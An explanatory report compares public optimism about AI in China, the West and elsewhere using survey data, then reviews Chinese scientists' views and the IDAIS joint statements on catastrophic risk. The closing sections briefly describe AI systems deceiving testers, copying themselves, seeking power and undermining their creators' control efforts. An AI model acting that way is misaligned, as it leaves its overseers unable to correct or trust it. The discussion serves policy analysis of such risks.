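# How optimism about AI differs between China, the West and other countries

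## What the surveys ask and how large the gap is

People in China, India and much of Southeast Asia expect more good from artificial intelligence (AI) than people in the United States, Britain and Canada do. The best-known evidence comes from the Ipsos AI Monitor, which the polling company Ipsos has run every year since 2022. In the 2026 survey, 85% of respondents in China agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 38% in the United States and 34% in Canada. Other pollsters have found a similar pattern. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026), a report for the polling company Gallup, finds that optimism outweighs concern across 37 countries, but that worry is high in Western ones.

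For the 2026 wave, Ipsos interviewed 23,532 adults in 32 countries between 20 March and 3 April. It surveys people mainly online, and it cautions in its report on an earlier wave, *Global Views on A.I. 2023* (2023), that its samples in India, Indonesia, Thailand and eleven other countries are more urban, educated or affluent than the general population. The "global average" in these reports is the average of the country results, not adjusted for population, so Singapore counts as much as India.

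Most people who quote the numbers got them from the AI Index, a yearly report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Its chapter on public opinion reprints Ipsos data. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) included the 2023 wave. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) moved the country gap from the back of the report to the opening pages, as one of the top takeaways. It compared China (83%), Indonesia (80%) and Thailand (77%) with Canada (40%), the United States (39%) and the Netherlands (36%).

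*Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the investment firm BOND, puts the Chinese and American results on their own slide, citing Ipsos by way of Stanford. The note under the slide credits the 2024 survey but gives the sample from the first wave in late 2021, which was 19,504 adults in 28 countries. The error doesn't affect the percentages, but it shows how indirectly the survey was being cited by then.

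### The wording of the question

The headline figure comes from a single survey question, called the net-benefit question here. Ipsos asks respondents how much they agree or disagree that "products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks", then adds those who agree "very" much to those who agree "somewhat". Stanford HAI and others report the total as "optimism" about AI, and the word has that narrow meaning here unless another measure is named.

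In the first wave, which predated ChatGPT, respondents also heard a definition of AI. According to Ipsos' *Global Opinions and Expectations about Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the interviewers' text described it as "computers and robots doing things that traditionally require using human intelligence", which applies equally to a translation app, a warehouse robot and a film recommendation.

The statement is in the present tense and concerns things people can buy or use. It does not mention systems more capable than humans, mass death or people losing control of AI. A respondent can therefore agree with it and still believe that some later system might be catastrophic. Somebody who disagrees may have no fear of catastrophe and simply find customer service chatbots a nuisance.

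The question also has smaller gaps. It doesn't specify whether respondents should consider benefits to themselves or to their country. It doesn't measure the size of the benefits, so a person who expects slight benefits and even slighter drawbacks gives the same answer as one who expects the end of disease. Nor does it distinguish AI products from the companies and governments that run them. People can approve of AI without always trusting the products. Ipsos' *AI in Asia* (2026) reports that 79% of people in China, the most approving country in the survey, do not always trust AI tools but use them anyway, the highest share in the region.

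### The 2026 results

| Country | Agree that AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks (2026) |
|---|---|
| China | 85% |
| India | 80% |
| Indonesia | 77% |
| Thailand | 74% |
| *Average of 32 countries* | *55%* |
| United States | 38% |
| Britain | 38% |
| Netherlands | 38% |
| Germany | 37% |
| Canada | 34% |

These figures count only the people who agree, while a net score subtracts the people who disagree. In China 85% agreed and 10% disagreed, for a net score of plus 75. In the United States 38% agreed and 48% disagreed, for a net score of minus 10. The gap between the two countries is therefore 47 points in agreement and 85 points in net score. Both figures are correct, so a quoted "gap" is ambiguous unless the measure is named.

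The net score is informative because countries differ in how many people take neither side. In the 2025 wave, 43% of respondents agreed in both Britain and the Netherlands, but 33% disagreed in Britain, compared with 41% in the Netherlands. More British respondents took neither side, so Britain had a net score of plus 10 and the Netherlands had plus 2.

The net score, which is agreement minus disagreement, also captures changes that agreement alone misses. Between 2025 and 2026, American agreement fell from 42% to 38% and disagreement rose from 41% to 48%, so the net score fell from plus 1 to minus 10. Disagreement rose more than agreement fell because the share of people without a view also shrank.

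Even so, a country's measured optimism depends on which answers a survey offers. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) cites a Pew survey that included a middle answer. In that survey, 37% of Americans chose the middle answer and 9% were more excited than concerned. The 9% is far below the 38% in the Ipsos survey, though both figures are for Americans.

### Excitement, nervousness, the economy and jobs

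Ipsos also asks the same respondents about several other statements, four of which matter for interpreting the net-benefit result. One is that AI products and services make them excited. In 2026, 83% of respondents in China agreed, compared with 79% in India, 77% in Thailand, 76% in Indonesia and 33% in the United States. In all four Asian countries, excitement is within three points of optimism, so the two items seem to measure much the same feeling there.

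Nervousness behaves quite differently. One might expect it to be the mirror image of excitement, low wherever excitement is high. Here are the 2026 shares who said that AI products and services make them nervous:

| Country | Nervous (2026) | Optimistic on the net-benefit question (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 64% | 38% |
| India | 63% | 80% |
| Thailand | 61% | 74% |
| Germany | 41% | 37% |
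| China | 40% | 85% |

You can infer very little about a country's optimism about AI from how nervous it is. Germans and Chinese are about equally nervous, but their optimism differs by 48 points. Thais are nearly as nervous as Americans but almost twice as likely to think AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Part of the reason is that many people feel both excited and nervous, according to Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), which also reports that the two feelings have become almost equally common worldwide. On Ipsos's numbers, the claim that Asia is unafraid of AI would be false for India and Thailand.

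The optimistic countries also differ in what they expect AI to do for the national economy. In China 77% expect the growing use of AI to improve the economy, compared with 65% in India and 38% in Indonesia. The figure is 24% in the United States and 14% in Canada. Indonesians are nearly as approving of AI products as Indians, yet the share who expect an economic gain is closer to the American level than to the Chinese. People can evidently like what AI does for them without expecting it to help the economy. In China the two go together, which gives at least some support to an economic explanation of Chinese optimism.

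Ipsos asks how likely it is that AI will replace the respondent's current job within five years. In 2026, 64% of workers in Thailand and 52% in China called this likely, compared with 25% in the United States. Thailand and China are more optimistic about AI than the United States, yet their workers are at least twice as likely to expect it to replace their jobs.

Ipsos found the same pattern in 2023, when workers in Southeast Asia were the most likely to expect major disruption to their jobs and workers in Northern Europe the least, with differences of up to 50 points. Young people, like people in Thailand and China, were more favourable to AI and also expected more upheaval from it. In the 2023 survey, 62% of Generation Z, the youngest group, were optimistic on the net-benefit question, compared with 43% of baby boomers. The following year, Ipsos (2024) found that 46% of Generation Z expected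 AI to replace their current job within five years, against 26% of boomers.

The question about whether AI will replace respondents' current jobs within five years probably measures how much they think AI will be able to do, and how soon, more than it measures dread. Respondents can take replacement to mean unemployment or a different and better job. Ipsos notes that respondents in China, India and Thailand have higher hopes of AI for their own jobs than for employment in their country as a whole. A Chinese office worker can apparently expect AI to replace their current job within five years and still be optimistic about the work that follows.

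Averaged over countries, 11% of respondents in 2025 thought it "very likely" that AI would replace their job within five years, and about a quarter thought it "somewhat likely". Most of the people counted as answering "likely" therefore chose the weaker option.

Americans show the opposite combination. Few expect to lose their own job to AI, but 64% expect it to lead to fewer jobs in the country over the next twenty years, according to a Pew survey reprinted in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Pessimism about employment in general is also common outside the United States. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports it from 37 countries. Low American optimism about AI therefore does not necessarily reflect people's fear of losing their own jobs.

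### Neither Asia nor the West answers as a block

Japan is an exception to the contrast that the country averages suggest between an optimistic Asia and a pessimistic West. In the 2025 wave, Japanese optimism was 48%, the same as in Ireland and Hungary and one point below Germany. In 2026, only 31% of Japanese respondents were nervous about AI, a smaller share than in China, but excitement was also low in Japan. The Japanese public seems more indifferent to AI than hopeful or fearful.

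Ipsos found in 2026 that 74% of South Koreans were excited about AI, but 55% expected it to make the wider job market worse and only 14% expected an improvement. In Singapore, nearly as many people were nervous about AI (58%) as excited (61%). Singaporeans also shared the South Korean worry about jobs in general.

Ipsos (2025) found that the five Western publics most nervous about AI were all in English-speaking countries: Australia (67%), the United States, Canada and Ireland (64% each) and Britain (61%). Nervousness was lower in Germany (46%), Italy (44%) and Poland (40%). Lower nervousness in continental Europe did not always come with greater optimism. Italians (53%) and Poles (50%) were more optimistic than Britons (43%), but the French (41%) were slightly less so.

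Optimism is also high in parts of Latin America. In 2025, Mexico (70%) and Peru (69%) ranked above South Korea and India (both 67%). The gap between China and the United States is very large, but the two are near opposite ends of the range, and most countries fall somewhere between them.

### The trend since 2022

Four earlier waves can show whether the gap is growing. The table gives agreement with the net-benefit question from each year's own report. The 2022 column covers interviews from November and December 2021, which Ipsos published in January 2022.

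| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 78% | – | 83% | – | 85% |
| India | 71% | 65% | 62% | 67% | 80% |
| Indonesia | – | 78% | 80% | 85% | 77% |
| Thailand | – | 74% | 77% | 78% | 74% |
| Britain | 38% | 46% | 46% | 43% | 38% |
| Germany | 37% | 42% | 47% | 49% | 37% |
| United States | 35% | 37% | 39% | 42% | 38% |
| Netherlands | 33% | 43% | 36% | 43% | 38% |
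| Canada | 32% | 38% | 40% | 40% | 34% |
| *Average of countries in the wave* | *52%* | *54%* | *55%* | *56%* | *55%* |

The biggest shift in the whole series is in nervousness, which this table does not show. Between the 2022 and 2023 waves, the average share of nervous respondents rose from 39% to 52%. It rose from 52% to 63% in the United States and from 32% to 52% in France. Ipsos attributes the jump to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released between the two waves. The timing fits, and nervousness rose in every country for which Ipsos had a comparison, but the waves were eighteen months apart, so nobody can separate ChatGPT's effect from that of other events.

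Average optimism rose slightly over the same period, from 52% to 54%. Since then, average nervousness has moved by only a few points in either direction. China is an exception, with nervousness rising from 30% in the first wave to 34% in 2024 and 40% in 2026. Chinese respondents remain less nervous than most, but their nervousness has grown more than their optimism.

Optimism about AI rose slowly up to 2025, with the fastest gains in the places where it had started lowest. Stanford HAI highlighted this in its 2025 AI Index, citing rises since 2022 of 8 points in Britain and 10 in Germany. The 2026 edition reported a further global increase, from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025.

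Ipsos's own report for 2025 gives a lower average, 56%, which makes the rise one point instead of four. Stanford HAI mentions in a footnote that Ipsos supplied it with Chinese data for 2025 that may be missing from Ipsos's published reports, but adding China would explain only one point of the three-point difference. Stanford HAI puts the Chinese gain since 2022 at 9 points, which implies 87% in 2025, and adding a country at 87% to thirty countries averaging 56% raises the average to 57%. The smaller rise is safer to quote because it comes from the company that ran the survey.

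Optimism then fell in 17 of 28 countries between 2025 and 2026. It dropped 12 points in Germany and 5 in Britain, returning both to exactly their first-wave levels. It also fell 8 points in Indonesia, so the decline was not confined to sceptical countries. The average hardly changed, partly because optimism rose 13 points in India. Excitement there also rose 14 points, while nervousness stayed almost level. Such a large rise in one year may reflect a change in mood or in who answered, and it would be rash to conclude much from it before another wave confirms it.

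Indonesia ranks first in the published waves of 2023 and 2025, which don't include China. A reader comparing each of those rankings with the next year's could wrongly conclude that China overtook Indonesia in 2024 and again in 2026. China's absence also affects the average slightly. Without China, the 2026 figure would be 54% instead of 55%.

The gap between Chinese and American optimism was 43 points in 2022, 44 in 2024, 45 in 2025 and 47 in 2026. These are four of the five waves, and the 2025 gap relies on an unpublished figure. Changes of a point or two between waves are too small to mean anything. Nearly all of the present gap already existed in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT was released.

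## Why the answers differ

People in China may appear more optimistic about AI than Americans partly because of who is surveyed. Ipsos treats its samples in the United States, Britain and Canada as representative, but its samples in China, India, Indonesia and Thailand lean towards urban, educated or affluent people. Ipsos (2026) describes its Indian results as the views of a "higher socio economic class". If well-off city dwellers like AI more than everyone else, these samples overstate optimism in their countries.

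### How much the samples could explain

In Ipsos's survey, 85% of Chinese respondents and 38% of Americans agreed that AI has more benefits than drawbacks. Even if the Chinese respondents represent only one segment of adults and nobody outside it agrees, national agreement in China would exceed the American level as long as that segment makes up more than about 45% of adults (38/85). If the segment is half of all adults and people outside it agree half as often as those in it, national agreement would be 64%.

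The calculation does not account for selection within the segment. People who sign up for online surveys may like technology more than neighbours with the same income and schooling. The calculation also assumes that every answer reflects what the respondent really thinks.

The real difference between social classes is probably much smaller than the calculation allows. The best evidence comes from the 2019 World Risk Poll, which Gallup conducted for the safety charity Lloyd's Register Foundation. Neudert, Knuutila and Howard (2020) analysed it in *Global Attitudes Towards AI, Machine Learning & Automated Decision Making*. Across 142 countries, 47% of executives and officials expected AI to mostly help people in their country, compared with 38% of agricultural workers and 35% of service workers. On those figures, a sample of only executives would overstate the optimism of a country of service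 workers by 12 points. The difference within China could be larger, but it would have to be several times larger to account for a 47-point gap.

Ipsos's result for China is similar to one from a survey of elite students. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, asked 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, the two most prestigious in China, whether AI will do more good than harm for society. Of these students, 80% agreed, compared with the 83% that Ipsos reported for China that year. Ipsos's respondents may be something of an elite themselves, or optimism in China may not vary much by class, but these two figures alone don't show which.

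### What differently built surveys find

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. It found that 57% of people in emerging economies trust AI systems and 84% accept their use, compared with 39% and 65% in advanced economies. The differences hold after controlling for age and education.

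Those controls help less than they appear to. In effect, they compare a 30-year-old graduate in Mumbai with a 30-year-old graduate in Manchester, which removes the effect of having too many young graduates in the Indian sample. They can't remove the effects of living in a city, having money or belonging to a survey panel, and this survey was also conducted online. Stanford HAI notes that its Nigerian respondents were disproportionately urban and educated. It adds that the high use of AI at work reported in emerging economies contrasts with population-level data, which show adoption rising with national income.

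The 2019 World Risk Poll is a better check because it included China and used probability samples, in which every adult has a known chance of selection. Gallup interviewed 154,195 people face to face or by telephone. It described AI as machines or robots that can think and decide for themselves, and asked whether it would mostly help or mostly harm people in the respondent's country over the next 20 years. The last column below leaves out everyone who said "neither" or gave no opinion.

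| | Mostly help | Mostly harm | "Help" among those who chose a side |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 59% | 9% | 87% |
| Southeast Asia | 37% | 25% | 60% |
| South Asia | 31% | 33% | 48% |
| North America | 41% | 47% | 47% |
| Europe | 38% | 43% | 47% |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 26% | 49% | 35% |

China is as unusual in the World Risk Poll as it is in the Ipsos data. Among Ipsos respondents who took a side in 2026, 89% in China and 44% in the United States thought AI had more benefits than drawbacks. The equivalent World Risk Poll figures are similar, at 87% for China and 47% for North America, despite a different kind of sample, a different question and interviews done before ChatGPT. The shares of all respondents look different because about a third of Chinese respondents in the World Risk Poll did not choose a side. By that measure, China differs from North America most in how few people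 expect harm, since it is 38 points lower on "mostly harm" but only 18 points higher on "mostly help".

South Asia, by contrast, looks just like North America. (Neudert and colleagues conclude that South Asians are much more likely to expect benefits, but their figures don't support that.) The next wave, Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2021* (2022), was similar. In Eastern Asia, 57% of people expected AI to mostly help and 13% expected it to mostly harm, while in Southern Asia more people expected harm than help. Ipsos found that 71% of respondents in India were optimistic at the end of the same year, so timing can't explain the contrast. Wording might explain part of it, since machines that make decisions are a more alarming subject than the products and services Ipsos asked about. But only 31% of people in Southern Asia had used the internet in the previous month, and Ipsos's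 online survey couldn't reach the rest.

Probability samples have weaknesses too. In 2019 the typical response rate in North America was 6%, and people who answer may differ from those who don't.

*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports a more recent Pew Research Center survey of nationally representative samples in 25 countries, not including China. Interviewers went to people's homes in India and Indonesia and telephoned people in most of the richer countries. The question was whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The last column gives the share who were optimistic in Ipsos's survey that spring.

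| Country | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | Optimistic (Ipsos 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 38% | 10% | 42% |
| Canada | 45% | 45% | 9% | 40% |
| Britain | 39% | 46% | 13% | 43% |
| Netherlands | 34% | 48% | 16% | 43% |
| Indonesia | 32% | 49% | 14% | 85% |
| Germany | 29% | 53% | 17% | 49% |
| India | 19% | 39% | 16% | 67% |

Indonesia and the Netherlands are within two points of each other on each of the three answers to Pew's question, but 42 points apart in the Ipsos survey. The questions differ, and someone can worry about AI and still think it is worth having. Even so, Indonesians were the most optimistic public in Ipsos's published 2025 results, and it would be odd if they were no more excited about AI than the Dutch. Indians are less concerned than people in the Western countries in the table, but they are not unusually excited, and about a quarter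 gave no answer.

Many Indians may have had no opinion about AI. Poushter and colleagues found that fewer than half of Indians had heard or read even a little about it. A few months earlier, Gillespie and colleagues had found that 92% of their Indian respondents used AI tools at least every few months. The two results can't both be true of the Indian public as a whole. The second presumably describes Indians who are online, the group that Ipsos also reaches.

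The sampling problem is much worse for India and Indonesia than for China. GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* (2026) also separates China from the other two, listing India and Indonesia with the United States as countries where young people are more concerned about AI, and China as one where they are less concerned. China's optimism persists when the survey method changes, but the optimism measured in India and Indonesia may be largely that of people who are online and doing well.

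### Habits of answering and hidden criticism

Some people tend to agree with any survey statement, and this habit may be more common in some countries than in others. It could inflate the net-benefit result, since that question asks for agreement. Ipsos's question on nervousness can help limit the effect because it asks for agreement with a negative statement, so someone who agrees with everything would say yes to both.

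In China, 40% agreed in 2026 that AI makes them nervous, so at most 40% of respondents there agree with every statement. If that many are excluded, 45 of the remaining 60 points still agree that AI has more benefits than drawbacks. That is 75%, far above the uncorrected American figure of 38%. The same correction lowers India's figure from 80% to 46% and Thailand's from 74% to 33%, below the United States. These are worst cases, since many Indians and Thais are surely both nervous and hopeful. But a habit of agreeing could in principle explain Thailand's whole lead over the United States, but not China's.

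China also stood out in the World Risk Poll, even though respondents chose whether AI would help or harm rather than agreeing or disagreeing with a statement.

It is harder to rule out that Chinese respondents hide their real views. The Chinese government promotes AI as a national priority, and some respondents may feel that criticising AI is unwise. But this would explain the whole gap with the United States only if more than half of the Chinese respondents who agreed (47 of the 85 percentage points) were hiding their real view. Chinese respondents also tell Ipsos fairly openly about other doubts, including nervousness about AI and a lack of trust in AI tools.

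People who want to hide their views can also avoid the question. In the 2019 World Risk Poll, 32% of Chinese respondents said "neither" or gave no opinion. If all of them secretly expected harm, the Chinese share expecting harm would rise from 9% to 41%, still below North America's 47%. This calculation leaves out people who said "mostly help" but didn't mean it. Concealment could plausibly shrink the gap a lot, but it would have to be very widespread to close it.

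### Expected economic gain

The difference in attitudes may be at least partly real, but the proposed explanations for it all rest on correlations between countries or between people. None has been tested in an experiment or anything like one.

The economic explanation is that people welcome AI where they expect it to make their country richer. Ipsos wrote in *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* (2025) that excitement "seems tied to economic outlooks", and gave Thailand, Indonesia and Malaysia as examples. A year later Indonesia no longer fitted this explanation, because about twice as many people there approved of AI products as expected AI to improve the economy. South Korea also fits poorly, because excitement about AI is high there but there is little hope that it will improve the job market.

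China fits the explanation that expecting economic gains from AI makes people optimistic about it, since large majorities there report both. But expecting those gains is itself a favourable opinion of AI, so people who think well of AI in general will tend to say yes to both questions. The correlation therefore doesn't show that economic hopes cause the optimism.

In the World Risk Poll, people in low-income and lower-middle-income countries were more likely than others to expect AI to do mostly harm, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *People and countries with lower incomes most wary of potential harms*. This contradicts a broader version of the argument, which holds that people in poorer countries are more hopeful because they have more to gain. Online surveys may find people in "emerging economies" hopeful in large part because poor people there are seldom online.

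### Trust in government

People may also be more relaxed about AI if they trust their government to control it. In Ipsos's 2025 data, republished by Stanford HAI, only 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country listed. The highest shares were in Singapore (81%), Indonesia (76%), Malaysia (73%) and Thailand (70%). Across 17 countries, this trust correlates strongly with optimism in the same survey (about 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect straight line). Poland (61% trust, 50% optimism) and South Korea (46% trust, 67% optimism) are the clearest exceptions. China's optimism most needs explaining, but the country is missing from the trust results, so these data can't show whether the explanation holds there.

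The link between trust in regulators and optimism about AI looks much weaker in Pew's survey. Poushter and colleagues found that 89% of Indians, 74% of Indonesians and 44% of Americans trust their own country to regulate AI effectively, which fits the pattern. But the share is also 70% in Germany, 68% in the Netherlands, 65% in Australia and 64% in Canada. Canada has about the lowest optimism in Ipsos's surveys, and about half of Australians told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI, so trust in regulators doesn't seem to be enough to make a public hopeful.

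The link is more consistent within countries. In 19 of the 25, people who are mainly excited about AI are more likely to trust their country to regulate it than people who are mainly concerned, by 12 to 35 percentage points. Gillespie and colleagues found that confidence in laws, safeguards and the organisations behind AI was the strongest predictor of trust in AI systems, ahead of expected benefits. They caution that their model shows association, not causation. Trust in regulation could make people more positive about AI, but people who see little danger in AI also have little reason to doubt the regulator. Trust in regulation also varies by political party. In the United States, 54% of Republicans and Republican leaners trusted their country to regulate AI, compared with 36% of Democrats and Democratic leaners. In most of the countries Pew surveyed, supporters of the governing party were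 more trusting than other people.

### Experience, appetite for change and culture

Gillespie and colleagues found that people in countries with higher AI use generally trusted it more. In China, 89% of respondents used AI regularly or occasionally, compared with 53% in the United States. It seems more likely that people who already like AI use it more than that using AI makes people like it. In the 17 countries surveyed in both 2022 and 2024, the share of employees using AI at work rose from 54% to 67%, while trust fell in most of the countries and worry increased. In Brazil, the share who thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks dropped from 71% to 44%. If using AI reliably made people like it, trust should have risen over those two years, although news about AI's failures may have hidden a positive effect of use.

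Ipsos has suggested that some publics see AI as a way to change the status quo while others want to protect what they have. This would explain why comfortable countries are often wary of AI, but people with good reason to want change are not especially hopeful about it. In the 2021 World Risk Poll, 35% of people who had experienced discrimination over race, nationality, skin colour or sex expected AI to help and 35% expected harm, compared with 39% and 28% of everyone surveyed. The idea also does not easily explain why people in some low-income countries expected harm. A survey could test it fairly by asking people both how satisfied they are with life in their country and what they think of AI.

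Religion is the one cultural factor backed by large-scale survey data. Lloyd's Register Foundation reports that 32% of people who called religion important in their daily lives expected AI to mostly help, compared with 48% of those who did not. The gap held at every level of education. Because the comparison is worldwide, it may partly reflect optimism in Eastern Asia, which is populous and secular. Religion also doesn't explain the high optimism that Ipsos finds in India and Indonesia, where religion matters to most people.

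A shared East Asian attitude to technology does not explain the differences well either. In Pew's survey, 28% of Japanese were more concerned than excited about AI and 16% were more excited than concerned, compared with 29% and 17% of Germans. South Koreans were the least concerned of all those surveyed, at 16%. Japan and South Korea share much cultural history with China, but Japanese answers were closer to those of Germans than to those of South Koreans.

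## What Chinese scientists say about catastrophic risk

The surveys described so far don't cover catastrophic risk, which here means the possibility that AI kills much of humanity or leaves people permanently unable to control it. A person can be optimistic about the likely effects of AI products and still believe that such a catastrophe is possible, even if improbable.

Suppose someone thinks AI has a 95% chance of making life much better and a 5% chance of escaping human control and killing billions of people. That person would probably agree with Ipsos's statement that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, but might also want governments to stop companies from building the most advanced systems until someone can show they are safe. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, told Fortune (2025) that even a 1% chance of extinction would be unacceptable.

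Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, is both hopeful and worried about AI. He worked at American universities before joining Tsinghua University in 2004. In an interview reported by Jin (2025) in *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*, Yao said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly as capable as people across most tasks, was arriving faster than expected. He said that people everywhere could enjoy a better life if AI safety is governed well, but that AI lacks the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithms. Researchers in Yao's field, the theory of computation, can often prove that an algorithm always gives a correct answer, but nobody has comparable proofs about how a large AI model will behave.

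A month earlier, in June 2025, Yao had said more bluntly that "once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people." Yao also called for attention to "existential risks", or threats to humanity's survival. Both remarks appear in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), an American advocacy institute's memo that collects encouraging statements and was not meant to be a balanced sample.

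### The five joint statements

In October 2023 Yao and Bengio convened the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) with Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu who now works at Tsinghua. The non-profit Safe AI Forum supports the meetings and takes no money from corporate AI labs, according to IDAIS. Each of the five meetings so far has produced a joint statement.

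The table shows how the signatories of the first four described the gravest risk, and how many of the people on IDAIS's lists were based in China. The lists include company executives and policy experts as well as scientists.

| Meeting | Wording on the gravest risk | Signatories based in China |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades" | 4 of 19 |
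| Beijing, March 2024 | Unsafe AI "may pose catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes" | 13 of 24 |
| Venice, September 2024 | Loss of control or malicious use "could lead to catastrophic outcomes for all of humanity" | 12 of 32 |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Advanced future systems "may deceive humans and escape our control" | 15 of 32 |

At the Oxford meeting, the signatories warned that AI might soon help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction and that later systems might escape human control. They asked governments to register all models above a certain capability level, require independent audits and make sure any system crossing a "red line" can be shut down along with all its copies. They also wanted leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

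*Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), published by CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley, includes the statement in English and Chinese. The Chinese version is slightly stronger, since AI "will" (将) pose an existential risk in Chinese but only "may" in English. The difference is small because a risk is still only a chance, but nobody toned down this sentence for readers in China.

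In Beijing five months later, the signatories spelled out what the red lines should be. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has five:

- **Autonomous replication or improvement:** no AI system should copy or improve itself, or create others of similar or greater ability, without explicit human approval and assistance.
- **Power seeking:** no AI system should take actions that unduly increase its power and influence.
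- **Assisting weapon development:** no AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
- **Cyberattacks:** no AI system should be capable of launching, on its own, cyberattacks that do serious financial or comparable damage.
- **Deception:** designers and regulators should never face a system that can keep misleading them about how likely or able it is to cross the other four lines.

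The ban on deception helps enforce the others, because testing a system for dangerous behaviour is of little use if the system can fool the testers. Developers would have to show through tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs that their systems won't cross the lines. Countries would have to adopt matching rules to get access to global markets. The signatories left some terms open, including what counts as an "undue" increase in power, and asked for research to make the lines measurable before any system comes close to crossing them.

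Zhang Peng, the chief executive of the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, the head of research at TikTok's owner, ByteDance, signed the statement in Beijing. So some of the people who build China's AI models are also concerned about existential risk, at least as a possibility. On the second day, the group presented the red lines to Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee of the AI company 01.ai, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account from one of the organisations involved.

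The Venice meeting dealt mostly with institutions. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) asks states to prepare jointly for AI emergencies and proposes an international body to help them. It would require developers of the most capable models to submit a "safety case", a quantitative analysis meant to convince other scientists that a system is safe. It also calls for research into verification, so that governments could check the safety claims of developers and perhaps of other governments.

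Futurism criticised the Venice statement as detailed about remedies but vague about what the risks are and how they would come about. That is fair to the statement on its own, but it refers back to the Beijing red lines, which are more specific. The remedies also differ between two versions of the statement. The version Gardels printed in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* calls for safety and verification funds to grow to a third of spending on AI research and development, while the archived text calls only for "a significant fraction".

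The Shanghai statement addressed misalignment, which means AI systems pursuing goals that their makers did not intend. Earlier statements had mostly placed loss of control in the future, but the Shanghai signatories wrote that some existing systems already show "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators’ safety and control efforts". This description comes close to the deception red line from Beijing, though the signatories did not say that any system had crossed it. Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a newsletter from a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, describes the new wording as more urgent. The signatories asked for safety assurances from developers, red lines that outsiders can verify and research into systems that are safe by design.

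The fifth meeting, in London in April 2026, turned to people who use AI to attack others. Yao, Bengio, Russell and Zhang all signed the statement, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). Tsinghua AIR, the institute that Zhang founded, published the full text in Chinese and English in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026). The signatories predict that within a year, groups and individuals with minimal resources will have some of the cyberattack capabilities that only states used to have. They consider some damage "likely", or in the Chinese version "hard to avoid" (难以避免). They expect biological misuse to follow more slowly, and think AI may soon let far more people attempt attacks that would cause mass casualties.

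To prevent this, they want legally binding rules that require testing and delay the release of models with dangerous cyber capabilities. They are especially concerned about models whose weights anyone can download, since a company can't take these back once they are released. They also call for compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and other genetic material. They mention loss of control only as one of the later risks that the present trouble should warn people about.

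The London signatories also argue that people who like AI should care about catastrophe, because a serious disaster would destroy public trust and waste the benefits of AI. They compare this to Chernobyl, which damaged civilian nuclear power for decades, even though modern reactors are far safer.

### Where Chinese experts disagree

Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, goes further than the joint statements. According to MIRI, Zeng told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI poses a risk of human extinction in both the short and long term, and signed two open letters that year, one asking for a pause in giant AI experiments and one about extinction risk. Zeng and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua policy scholar, later backed a call to stop developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

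In April 2026 the American senator Bernie Sanders asked Zeng whether Yao was exaggerating existential risks, and whether Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, was exaggerating in putting the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20%. According to the transcript in the newsletter Pekingnology, Zeng broadly agreed with Yao and Hinton and said that nobody has a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough. Two months earlier, Zeng had also discussed the dangers of superintelligence with a Chinese interviewer, a commentator from *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) contains excerpts from the interview.

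Some scientists outside the IDAIS group have similar worries. Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, argued in Shanghai in 2025 that AI would develop faster once it controls its own training, and could then go beyond what humans can predict or control. Concordia AI considers this notable because Zheng had briefed the Politburo, the party's top leadership, on AI three months earlier, but safety took up only one slide of the speech. Gao Wen, a prominent computer scientist, has written about human extinction in newspapers for party readers, and Zhu Songchun, a leading AI researcher, has warned of loss of control.

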